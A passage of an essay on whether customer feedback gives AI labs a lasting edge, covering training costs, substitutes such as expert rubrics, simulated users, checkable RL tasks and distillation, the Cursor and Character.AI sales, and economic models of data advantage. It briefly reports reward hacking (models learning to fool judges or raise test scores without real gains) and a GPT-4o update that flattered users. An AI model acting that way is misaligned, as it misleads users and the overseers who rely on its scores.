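A run of that size, 10^26 operations, would cost roughly $225 million by the formula that Denain and Wu use. This assumes that each chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, works at 25% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, so the run would need about 112 million chip-hours. A run with a lot of RL would cost more, because the chips would work less efficiently. But Anthropic spent at least $4.4 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, enough for about 20 runs at $225 million each.

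Most of the money for research computing evidently goes to experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it took 22.6% and 12.3%.

That explains how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar outside view. It offers a guess that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% to 80% of overall progress, and lists computing for experiments among the things algorithmic progress depends on. Inference sales can therefore speed up progress in general capability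 by paying for experiments, even if nobody trains on customers' prompts.

Some of the results don't reach paying customers, at least for a while. Kaplan's charts end with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

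The lead gained this way may not last, because a rival that learns which methods work can skip most of the experiments. If that is common, companies behind the frontier would be expected to spend a larger share of their research computing on final training. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

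## What labs without many customers do instead

A new lab can copy published methods instead of repeating the experiments behind them, but it still needs tasks to train its model on and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. An established lab gets some of both from its customers. The table lists the main alternatives to customers, roughly in the order a new lab would encounter them.

| Substitute | Main cost | What it replaces | What it misses |
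|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | Free to download, but expensive to train further | Pretraining | Anything the base model is bad at |
| Public conversations | Cleaning and filtering | Ordinary users' prompts and complaints | Recent models, long agent sessions, private work |
| Paid experts | Often around $100 an hour | Specialist customers | Problems nobody thought to ask about |
| Simulated environments and users | Engineers' time and computing | Customers' tasks and replies | People who are vague or change their minds |
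| Tasks with checkable answers | Mostly computing | Ratings and paid judges | Work that no program can check |
| Distillation | Tokens from a stronger model, and often a breach of its terms | Some of what a rival has already learned | Abilities the stronger model lacks |
| Public comparison sites | Free answers for the site's visitors | A/B tests | People doing their daily work |
| Partner companies | Staff time and some loss of control | Detailed reports from real work | Variety, and certainty that the partner will stay |
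| Buying a product | Tens of millions to tens of billions of dollars | Usage data, failure reports and revenue | Consent from the users, who may also leave |

### Other people's models and conversations

Cursor built its Composer models on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 instead of pretraining its own model. If Cursor's own training made up 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, as handyai reported, then Cursor used 5.7 times as much as Moonshot had, and starting from Kimi saved it relatively little compute. It probably saved more time and risk, since Cursor didn't need to learn how to pretrain a model with a trillion weights. Cursor could also offer customers a useful product sooner.

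A lab that starts from someone else's published base model inherits that model's weaknesses in particular subjects and languages, and it depends on others to publish the next one.

Besides WildChat, a lab can use LMSYS-Chat-1M, a free public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released it in 2023, using conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses on a free demonstration and comparison site. These chats show how people phrase requests and complain, but the answers come from models that are now very old. Meta's experience with stale prompts suggests that a lab should start with such a collection and replace it with conversations from its own model as soon as it can.

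### Experts and imitation customers

A lab that needs specialist work can pay specialists. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion has a point value, which can be negative for something harmful. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. If three criteria are worth +10, +5 and −8, an answer that meets the first and the last scores 2/15, or 13%.

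HealthBench is a test, but a lab can also use criteria like these as a reward in RL. The model can then practise on one conversation thousands of times without a physician reading the answers. Paying experts $100 an hour to spend an hour on each of 5,000 conversations would cost $500,000. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI labs, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than $85 an hour on average and over $1.5 million a day in total. That is roughly 17,000 hours of expert work a day.

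OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users when it hired the physicians. Many users asked about their health, but someone with chest pain usually can't tell whether the advice was correct. Experts are therefore useful even to a lab with many customers, and a new lab can hire the same people.

It is harder to hire people who behave like customers over a whole conversation, so labs also have models play customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave one model the role of a customer with private instructions, such as which item to exchange and what to accept if it is out of stock. The agent being tested had a shop's or an airline's tools and a written policy to follow. At the end, a program compared the company's database with the correct final state, so nobody had to judge the conversation. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and when it attempted each retail task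 eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

A model trained as an assistant is unusually cooperative when it plays a customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with mathematics and coding, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% of the time if the newly trained model did. A lab that tests its product only on polite, well-organised customers will overestimate how well it works. The better simulator still had to learn from real users' messages, although these were public and had been sent to other companies' models.

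### DeepSeek-R1 and answers a program can check

For some tasks, a lab needs neither customers nor judges. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems with answers that software could check. A mathematics answer had to match the known result, and a program had to pass its tests. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for reasoning because the model in training might exploit it.

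For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training compared them with one another. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its training signal is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A lab therefore needs problems that its model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

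The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. It had seen no worked examples after pretraining. However, its answers were unpleasant to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and then used RL. It collected about 600,000 good reasoning answers from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained on both sets before a final round of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%.

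DeepSeek put the cost of this training at only $294,000 in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. That excludes the base model, whose final training run had cost nearly $6 million. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments. The RL used about 80,000 checkable questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, about two and a half times the number of customer prompts in InstructGPT's RL.

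DeepSeek already had customers for its chatbot and API. But the gain in reasoning came from training on problems with known answers, and another lab with the same base model and chips could have produced it without selling anything. However, DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* that the base model's training data included web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of the model's ability may have come from a rival with many customers.

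R1 improved much less in software engineering, where running the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little RL on such tasks. Labs have since made a lot of progress on this. Composer 2.5 learned from attempts that ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. Cursor trained Grok 4.7 for longer, on harder tasks that take several hours. In 2026, checkable tasks include much of professional programmers' work, and a lab can build them from public code.

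The method is still weakest where nobody can write a program to check the result. A program can confirm that a calendar shows the right day in Auckland, but not that its owner will find it pleasant to use. Experts' criteria extend the method a little further, as in medicine, but they bring back a judge that the model may learn to fool.

### Copying a better model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model learns to reason better through RL or by imitation. An open model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after RL, and 72.6% when trained instead on the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had assembled for R1. For a lab that is behind, copying a stronger model can work better than RL and cost less.

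Distillation of this kind costs little. If each of 800,000 answers has 5,000 tokens, the lab needs 4 billion tokens. At the prices Axios listed in July 2026, those would have cost $24,000 from Grok 4.5 ($6 per million output tokens) or $100,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 ($25 per million).

This is why the big labs' terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. A lab that breaks the terms may lose its account or be sued. Even with permission, a model trained this way mainly learns what the other model already does, including its mistakes, so distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead. Established labs also distil their own strongest models into cheaper ones, and no one can cut off their access to those.

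### Borrowing an audience

A new lab can run something like an A/B test before it has users by putting its model on a public comparison site. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings with essentially the same formula that a reward model uses. The lab's main expense is the computing needed to answer visitors' questions.

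Large labs have made better use of LMArena than small ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The paper estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

Private testing also inflates the published rating if a lab reveals only its best result. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, by chance alone, average about 20 points above the true rating. A lab can avoid this by testing its chosen version again with new votes. Visitors to such a site also tend to ask short questions out of curiosity and judge the answers on the spot, so their votes favour answers that look good at first sight.

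Partner companies can report in detail on real work, but they may want something in return, such as a discount or influence over the product. Partnerships can also end abruptly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor after working with the company for almost four years.

### Sixty billion dollars for Cursor

That announcement came because Cursor had changed hands. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, had the Grok models but no coding tool as popular as Cursor. In April, Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, announced a partnership to train models. SpaceX also obtained the right to buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to "work together", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that SpaceX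 signed a binding agreement in June to buy the company for $60 billion in shares.

*SpaceX acquires Cursor to bolster xAI and court AI developers* (Lee, 2026) lists business customers, a community of developers and valuable code data among the things SpaceX gained. The $60 billion price makes little sense for the data alone, since it would pay 300,000 experts $100 an hour to work full-time for a year. SpaceX was also buying a working business, a team that knows how to train coding models and a place to sell Grok.

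SpaceX benefited from Cursor's data on developers' sessions before it owned the company. Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which had learned from that data, on 8 July, and the purchase closed on 14 August. A partnership was therefore enough for at least one round of training. In return, Cursor gained access to what it calls the largest fleet of GPUs in the world (Cursor, 2026).

By July, SpaceXAI had used those chips and sessions to build a competitive model, though not the best one. Its own chart showed Grok 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.8 on several tests, but Axios reported that the company didn't claim to beat its rivals' largest and latest models.

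SpaceX's ownership brought problems that Cursor didn't have when it was independent. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they used. SpaceX has now renamed it Grok Build. OpenAI had a different worry because of its past contract disputes with Musk's companies. Cursor's records contain a large, concentrated set of OpenAI models' answers to difficult programming requests, which the research firm IDC (2026) considers potentially valuable training data for Grok. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing these answers.

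OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor on 12 November, extended the deadline that day, and reversed the decision on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new agreement includes stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. So a company that buys a coding tool may own the session records without being free to train on all of them, because a competitor's model may have written the responses.

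The customer's half is also sensitive. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a possible problem that Cursor's engineers discovered in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced an assistant called Grok Bot in August. A business that trusted Cursor when it was independent may reasonably want to check what its contract allows the new owner to do, even though an investigation doesn't show that confidential data reached SpaceX.

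### An auction of chatbot characters

A company in a weaker position may end up selling its usage data. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its app, models and chats up for sale. The first offer was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up the day before. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

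Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI auction in December with a bid of over $32 million (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Disney is separately paying $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both sales need the court's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

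The chats come with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories. Character.AI says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, and under-18s' accounts and data are excluded. Forty-two attorneys general still object, and by their count the service holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by one of the attorneys general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

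The contract behind the first offer helps explain the objectors' concern. It required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks would lapse once the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy after that. The limits on the buyer's use of the chats therefore depend heavily on the terms of the judge's order.

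A lab that bought such a platform could also acquire models built on data the company had no legal right to collect. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that this may be true of Character.AI's models and wants the court to find out before anyone buys them. If Jones is right, removing the minors' accounts wouldn't remove what the models had already learned from those users' data.

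The bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million American accounts that don't belong to minors, and that price also includes the app, the brand and the models. Lawsuits and investigations surely lowered the bid, but companion chats are also poor data for making a model more capable, as Meta's results suggest, and old conversations quickly become outdated. A lab that wanted the chats for training would get more lasting value from keeping the service running, which would mean running a chatbot business.

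### Staff, and models that do research

A lab's own staff are usually its first users. They cost nothing extra if they would be using the model anyway, and the lab can use an employment policy to set out what it may do with their data. The lab also has all of their code, which makes it easier to turn a failed session into a practice task.

Staff are poor stand-ins for the public, however. They know how the model works and mostly write software, and at both Anthropic and OpenAI they missed faults that customers reported. But if a lab's next goal is a model that does AI research, its researchers are the right users.

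The next step is to let the model do some of the research. Google DeepMind described an early example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. This required no customer feedback because the evaluator could score each version by timing it.

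Anthropic has made this kind of work central to its plans. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the core business plan is "closing the loop". He equates this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. It has one of the largest inference businesses in the world, but evidently doesn't expect customers' feedback alone to keep it ahead.

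Automated research still requires chips. Suppose people spend six days designing an experiment, writing the code and studying the results, and computers spend four days running it. If AI does the people's part ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.6 days instead of ten, so research is 2.2 times as fast. If the lab also halves the running time by using twice as many chips, research is 3.8 times as fast. A lab with few customers can automate its research too, but it may have a weaker model to do the work and less money for chips.

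The score can also leave out what matters. It is easy to measure whether a calculation runs faster, but judging whether a new training method produces a better model depends on the tests. A model that runs thousands of experiments against one set of tests will find ways to raise the score that don't make the trained model more useful. Somebody still has to try the result on new problems, which customers do every day without being asked.

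### What four newer labs have chosen

Four well-funded new labs combine these substitutes in different ways. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, has had the least contact with customers. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, began by selling tools to people who train models. Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, started with software for programmers and plans to publish open models. Periodic Labs wants to build AI scientists and laboratories for them to work in.

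| Lab | Position as of | Funding | Product | Customers | Main source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | August 2026 | $7 billion in total | None | None | Its own researchers |
| Thinking Machines | October 2025 | $2 billion in its first round | Tinker, a service for training open models | Researchers and developers | What users need in order to train models |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion in its latest round | Asimov, an agent that answers questions about a company's code | Software teams | Engineers' questions about their own code |
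| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million in its first round | None on general sale | Industrial partners, including a chipmaker | Physical experiments |

Periodic plans to train models on problems with checkable answers outside mathematics and code. A model proposes a material, robots make it, and instruments measure whether it has the predicted properties. In its launch announcement, Periodic describes nature as the RL environment. The answers are hard to fake, but an experiment may take days, while a software test takes seconds, and each experiment uses up equipment and materials. The experiments give Periodic data that isn't on the internet and that no chatbot company can collect from its users, including records of failed experiments.

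Thinking Machines has expert customers. Someone who uses Tinker to train an open model can tell the lab which methods work and which tools are missing. This feedback should improve its training software, but the lab learns little from it about what an office worker wants from an assistant. Reflection chose customers much like Cursor's. Its plan for open models could bring it many users whose conversations it never sees, because companies can run open models on their own computers.

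### Staying out or releasing early

SSI has made the clearest case for having no customers. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) recounts that the company set out with one goal and one product, and described its approach as "scale in peace". In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that companies in the market have to join a rat race that forces difficult trade-offs on them. He also argued that SSI has more computing for research than its size suggests, because larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers and employ many people to build product features.

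The first argument fits what happened at Anthropic, which spent a long time looking for faults in how it served its models, and at OpenAI, which released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. A lab with no product avoids both problems. It also gives competitors no answers to train their own models on.

The argument about computing is weaker, at least when applied to Anthropic, which spent most of its computing budget on research in the first half of 2026. All the money SSI has raised since 2024 would have paid for less than ten months of that research computing. SSI is trying to grow quickly, and Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, that Nvidia's investment would let SSI increase its computing tenfold within a year. But SSI depends on its investors' continued confidence, whereas Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of its expenses.

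The main argument for early release is that it exposes requests and mistakes the lab can't foresee. It also shows whether anybody wants the product, which no test with checkable answers can do. Sutskever himself told Patel that letting the world see powerful AI before it is finished has value, and that a very capable learner would still have to learn particular jobs by being put to work.

How soon a lab should release something depends on what it is trying to build. A lab working on mathematics or faster training software can make a lot of progress without customers, since it can check the answers itself. A lab that wants its model to do accounting would probably learn more from ten accounting firms than from another year of simulated ones. It doesn't need a large inference business for that. It can release the model to a small group of demanding users, which avoids much of the cost of serving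 millions of people.

Even SSI may eventually need users for its research. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be close to its first launch. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) describes a product that would overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. SSI can develop the learning method with simulated people, but it can't find out how well the model adapts to real people until some use it.

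## Estimating how much the advantage is worth

SSI's investors are betting that a lab can go for years without customers, while SpaceX paid $60 billion for a company with many. To compare these bets, it would help to know how many months of progress customer feedback is worth. Labs don't publish a figure, but a few checks narrow it down, and economists have studied a very similar problem in web search.

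### Checking a lab's claim

Suppose a lab tells investors that its users give it a lead no rival can close. The investors could check the claim as follows:

1. Count the usable feedback, not the users. The lab must have permission to train on it, and it must contain some sign of what went wrong. In the earlier illustration, only one message in 830 qualified, and a lab with a hundred times another's traffic had forty times as many distinct tasks.
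2. Estimate how many errors the feedback can correct. Take 200 recent failures and ask whether customers noticed them, whether the corrections would help other people, and whether staff or automatic tests would have found them anyway.
3. Measure how fast the returns diminish. The lab can train otherwise identical models on 1%, 10% and 100% of its feedback and give them all the same tests.
4. Find out how soon a rival could get the same improvement by hiring experts, copying the lab's answers or waiting for better methods.

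Only the lab can carry out the third check. The lab should use fixed tests of capability as well as users' ratings, since Meta's chatbot characters became more popular without getting better at mathematics. A lab that has never trained a comparison model without its customers' data doesn't know how much the data helps either.

*Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, gives seven reasons why a firm with more customer data may have little advantage. Some products don't depend much on data, such as televisions, which people choose for their picture, however well they recommend programmes. Others improve quickly and then stop, as a smart thermostat does once it has learned what temperatures its owner likes. Data can also go out of date, as Meta found with its reward models, so a lab should count mainly recent feedback.

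### When a newcomer can win with less data

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out the theory for two firms, an incumbent I and an entrant E, that compete for the same customers in one period after another. Each firm's product has a basic value s and an additional value f(N), which the firm has learned from N earlier periods of sales. Either firm will sell at a loss now if winning customers makes its product valuable enough later. The entrant wins if its basic product is better by at least Δ, which one can write as

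Δ = (1 − δ) Σ δ^j [ f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j) ]

The sum runs over all future periods, j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. Δ is therefore a weighted average of how far ahead in learning the incumbent would be, comparing a future in which it wins every period with one in which the entrant does.

Suppose each period of sales adds 1 point of value, up to a maximum of 10, and δ is 0.9. An incumbent that has already learned everything offers 10 points from learning in every period. An entrant with no data offers 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, for a weighted average of 5.9. The entrant's basic product has to be 4.1 points better, rather than 10, because the entrant can discount it now and recover the money once it has learned. If δ is 0.99, because the periods are short or the investors are patient, half a point is enough. If δ is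 0.9 but the entrant learns twice as much from each period, up to 20 points, it can win with a basic product up to 1.7 points worse than the incumbent's.

A lab with better methods can thus overtake one with more data, as long as somebody pays for its early losses, as investors in AI have been willing to do. But in the model, if the two firms learn equally well and start with equally good products, the one with more data wins every period, and its lead grows until that firm has nothing left to learn.

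Hagiu and Wright distinguish *across-user learning*, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from *within-user learning*, in which it improves the product only for that customer. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's dietary needs is less convenient for that user to leave, but the model gets no better for anyone else. Hagiu (2024) makes a similar point in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* about companies that customise a model with their own data. The model becomes more useful to their staff, but none of what it learns reaches the general model. A lab may therefore have a secure business because many customers stay for these reasons, without having a lead in capability.

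The theory describes what customers will pay for and assumes that firms learn only from sales. AI labs also improve their models through research, which changes the basic value s. If s rises quickly for every firm, a newcomer can soon offer what the incumbent offers today, but the incumbent will have improved further by then. The theory doesn't determine how steep f is, so estimating it requires data.

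### What clicks are worth to a search engine

Usage gives a search engine a lasting lead only if more clicks improve its results and better results attract more users. Economists have tested both effects.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the first with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its past click data, from 0.1% to all of it. People rated the quality of the results for about 500 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

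On popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. On rare queries, which made up 74% of searches, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all of its data. The experiment couldn't show whether more data would eventually have brought Cliqz level with Google, and Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing. Klein and colleagues also cite a trial in which a Chinese search engine stopped using the market leader's autocomplete data, and clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

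Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied Bing, which has far more users than Cliqz had. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and estimated how the share of users who clicked the top result changed as searches for each query accumulated. Users' interest in a topic can change too, so the researchers used only the differences that came from changes in which result Bing ranked first. They fitted the curve

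r = α + β (n^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here r is the click rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the query, and θ sets how fast the returns diminish. With θ = 0 the curve is a straight line, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes α + β ln n, so every doubling of n adds the same amount. The estimates were θ = 0.95 and β = 0.0056, so a doubling adds roughly half a percentage point. Allcott and colleagues calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and extends a curve from new queries to established ones.

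They tested the second link in a field experiment, first published in January 2025, with 2,354 American desktop users. Some Google users received $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and for some of them a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. The worse results reduced Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Google's users seem to have stayed for other reasons, such as never having tried Bing. Of those who switched for $10, a third chose to keep Bing when the payment ended.

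When the researchers combined the two links in a simulation, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%. They conclude that forcing Google to share its data would do little for competition, whereas Klein and colleagues consider sharing necessary, though probably not sufficient. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cliqz had so little data on rare queries that every click helped, while Bing already had much more data and gained less from each extra click. A new AI lab is more like Cliqz, so it can expect to handle common requests well and to be weaker on rare ones, which may together make up most of the work.

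### How language models differ from search

A click is an easily collected and fairly clear signal, and a search engine can use it automatically. Hagiu counts Google's search engine among the rare products with naturally strong feedback, and notes that chatbot makers have had to add ways of getting it, such as asking users to choose between two answers. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) argue that people's exchanges with a model are too complex to support a system that improves itself as efficiently as search does. That was a fair description of chat in mid-2025. Coding agents have since come closer to search, because developers constantly give feedback by keeping or deleting what the agent writes.

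A language model also learns more from each correction than a search engine does. A search engine learns about a query mainly from clicks on that query and similar ones. But a model that has learned to handle daylight saving in Auckland will probably handle it better in Santiago too, even if no user there has reported a mistake. This helps every lab, but it probably helps a small one most, because it has fewer examples. A small lab can also start from an open model that already handles most requests, while a new search engine starts with no click data.

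A new search engine can't undercut Google on price, because Google charges searchers nothing. Language models cost enough to run that labs charge for heavy use, and Asoni and colleagues point out that this lets newcomers compete on price. Their survey of business leaders also found companies using several suppliers at once. These customers can quickly move work to a better model, so they probably respond more to quality than searchers do. A lab that gets ahead will attract more feedback, but it can lose customers within months if its next model disappoints.

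### A lead measured in months

A simple curve shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a model's error rate falls with the amount of usable feedback n as

e(n) = c × n^(−a)

where c and a are constants. **The exponent a is an assumption**, not an estimate from any lab. If a is 0.1, a lab with a hundred times as much feedback as its rival has 100^(−0.1) = 0.63 times the errors, a cut of 37%.

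If better methods, more computing and everything else except customer feedback cut errors by 5% a month at both labs, the rival would need about nine months to reach the leader's present error rate, because 0.95^9 ≈ 0.63.

In that calculation, feedback reduces every kind of error. If it affects only a fifth of them, the leader's errors are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.926 times the rival's. The leader then has 7.4% fewer errors, a lead the rival can match in about a month and a half.

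| Assumed exponent | Cut in errors if feedback reaches them all | Lead | Cut if feedback reaches a fifth | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 4.5 months | 4% | 0.8 months |
| 0.1 | 37% | 9 months | 7% | 1.5 months |
| 0.2 | 60% | 18 months | 12% | 2.5 months |

Doubling the exponent doubles the lead if feedback can correct every error, but the share of errors it can correct matters even more in this estimate. If that share is a fifth, unlimited feedback gives a lead of only 4.4 months, because the other four fifths of the errors remain.

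The experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a very rough idea of that share. Gemini 3 Flash fixed its answers 19 percentage points more often when it saw users' complaints, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so 27 points more often. About 48% of the complaints seemed to apply to anyone who asked the same question. If those two figures are independent, only about 9% to 13% of the problems users complained about both needed the complaint to be fixed and had a fix that would help other people. A share of 10% would shorten the nine months to about three weeks. But these were chats from 2023 and 2024, and the share could be much higher for an agent working with a company's undocumented software.

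The result also depends on how fast other progress cuts errors. If it cuts them by 10% a month instead of 5%, the nine months become a little over four, and at 2% a month they become almost two years. Customer feedback is therefore worth the most time when research has slowed down, and research had not slowed down in 2026.

On this curve, a lab with a constant hundredfold lead in feedback stays nine months ahead, even if both labs' feedback doubles. The leader would improve faster than its rival only if the ratio of its feedback to its rival's kept growing. If that ratio grew tenfold every year, the leader would gain another four and a half months each year, or less than one month if feedback reached only a fifth of the errors. A lab that claims its advantage compounds should therefore be able to show that its share of the world's usable feedback is rising.

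The rival may also be able to catch up faster by training on the leader's answers than by doing its own research. If it can copy the improvement this way in two months, the lead is worth two months, even if the curve implies a longer one.

Small differences in error can still matter a lot to customers. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where the last percentage point of accuracy may be worth more than the first ninety. Small differences also matter on long tasks. If an agent must get 100 steps right and has a 1% chance of failing at each, it finishes 37% of its tasks. A 37% cut in errors raises its completion rate to 53%, which customers would surely notice, while the 7.4% cut raises it only to 39%.

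### What happened at Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Billions of people use Meta's apps, but its models have usually trailed those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the number of users alone doesn't decide who has the best model. *The Salience of Data*, a July 2026 article in the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, noted that Meta had only just entered the market for coding models, with Muse Spark 1.1. The article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have more computing power than Meta in the next few years, so a shortage of chips probably isn't the reason. Meta's choices of staff, training methods and products are more plausible causes. Its users also mostly chat, which does little to improve a model at difficult work. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, so its managers evidently didn't think its users provided all the data they needed.

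Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 model was close to the leaders on public tests. Grok had been available to subscribers of the social network X for just over a year, so xAI had far less feedback than OpenAI. But it had plenty of money, a huge chip cluster in Memphis, experienced researchers, posts from X, and several years of other labs' published methods. Its record shows that a lab can get near the frontier quickly without a large inference business, at least if it can afford the chips, though staying there may be harder. SpaceX's decision to buy Cursor suggests that its managers thought Grok needed developers' feedback to compete in coding.

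Anthropic seems to be the best evidence that usage is valuable. It has fewer consumers than OpenAI but a very strong business in coding, where feedback is unusually informative. MBI Deep Dives quotes an argument that Claude Code led the market because it had one of the largest groups of users, whose sessions helped improve the product, which in turn attracted more users.

The timing doesn't fit that argument very well. According to the newsletter, Anthropic's coding model had its greatest success with customers from December 2025. Anthropic had begun asking consumers for permission to train on their sessions only a few months earlier, so the models that made Claude Code successful can't have learned much from customers' sessions. Customers may have helped in other ways, by reporting failures and providing revenue. But Anthropic had chosen early to concentrate on coding, and it could train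 on tasks with tests and on its own engineers' work. Sessions collected since then may be helping extend the lead, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, even though it had more paying customers than ever, which suggests that usage does not reliably lead to more usage. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, puts quarterly revenue growth at 141% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, and estimates that monthly sales barely rose between July and September. The 45% figure is consistent with nearly flat monthly sales because sales had climbed so fast in spring that June was already far above the second quarter's average.

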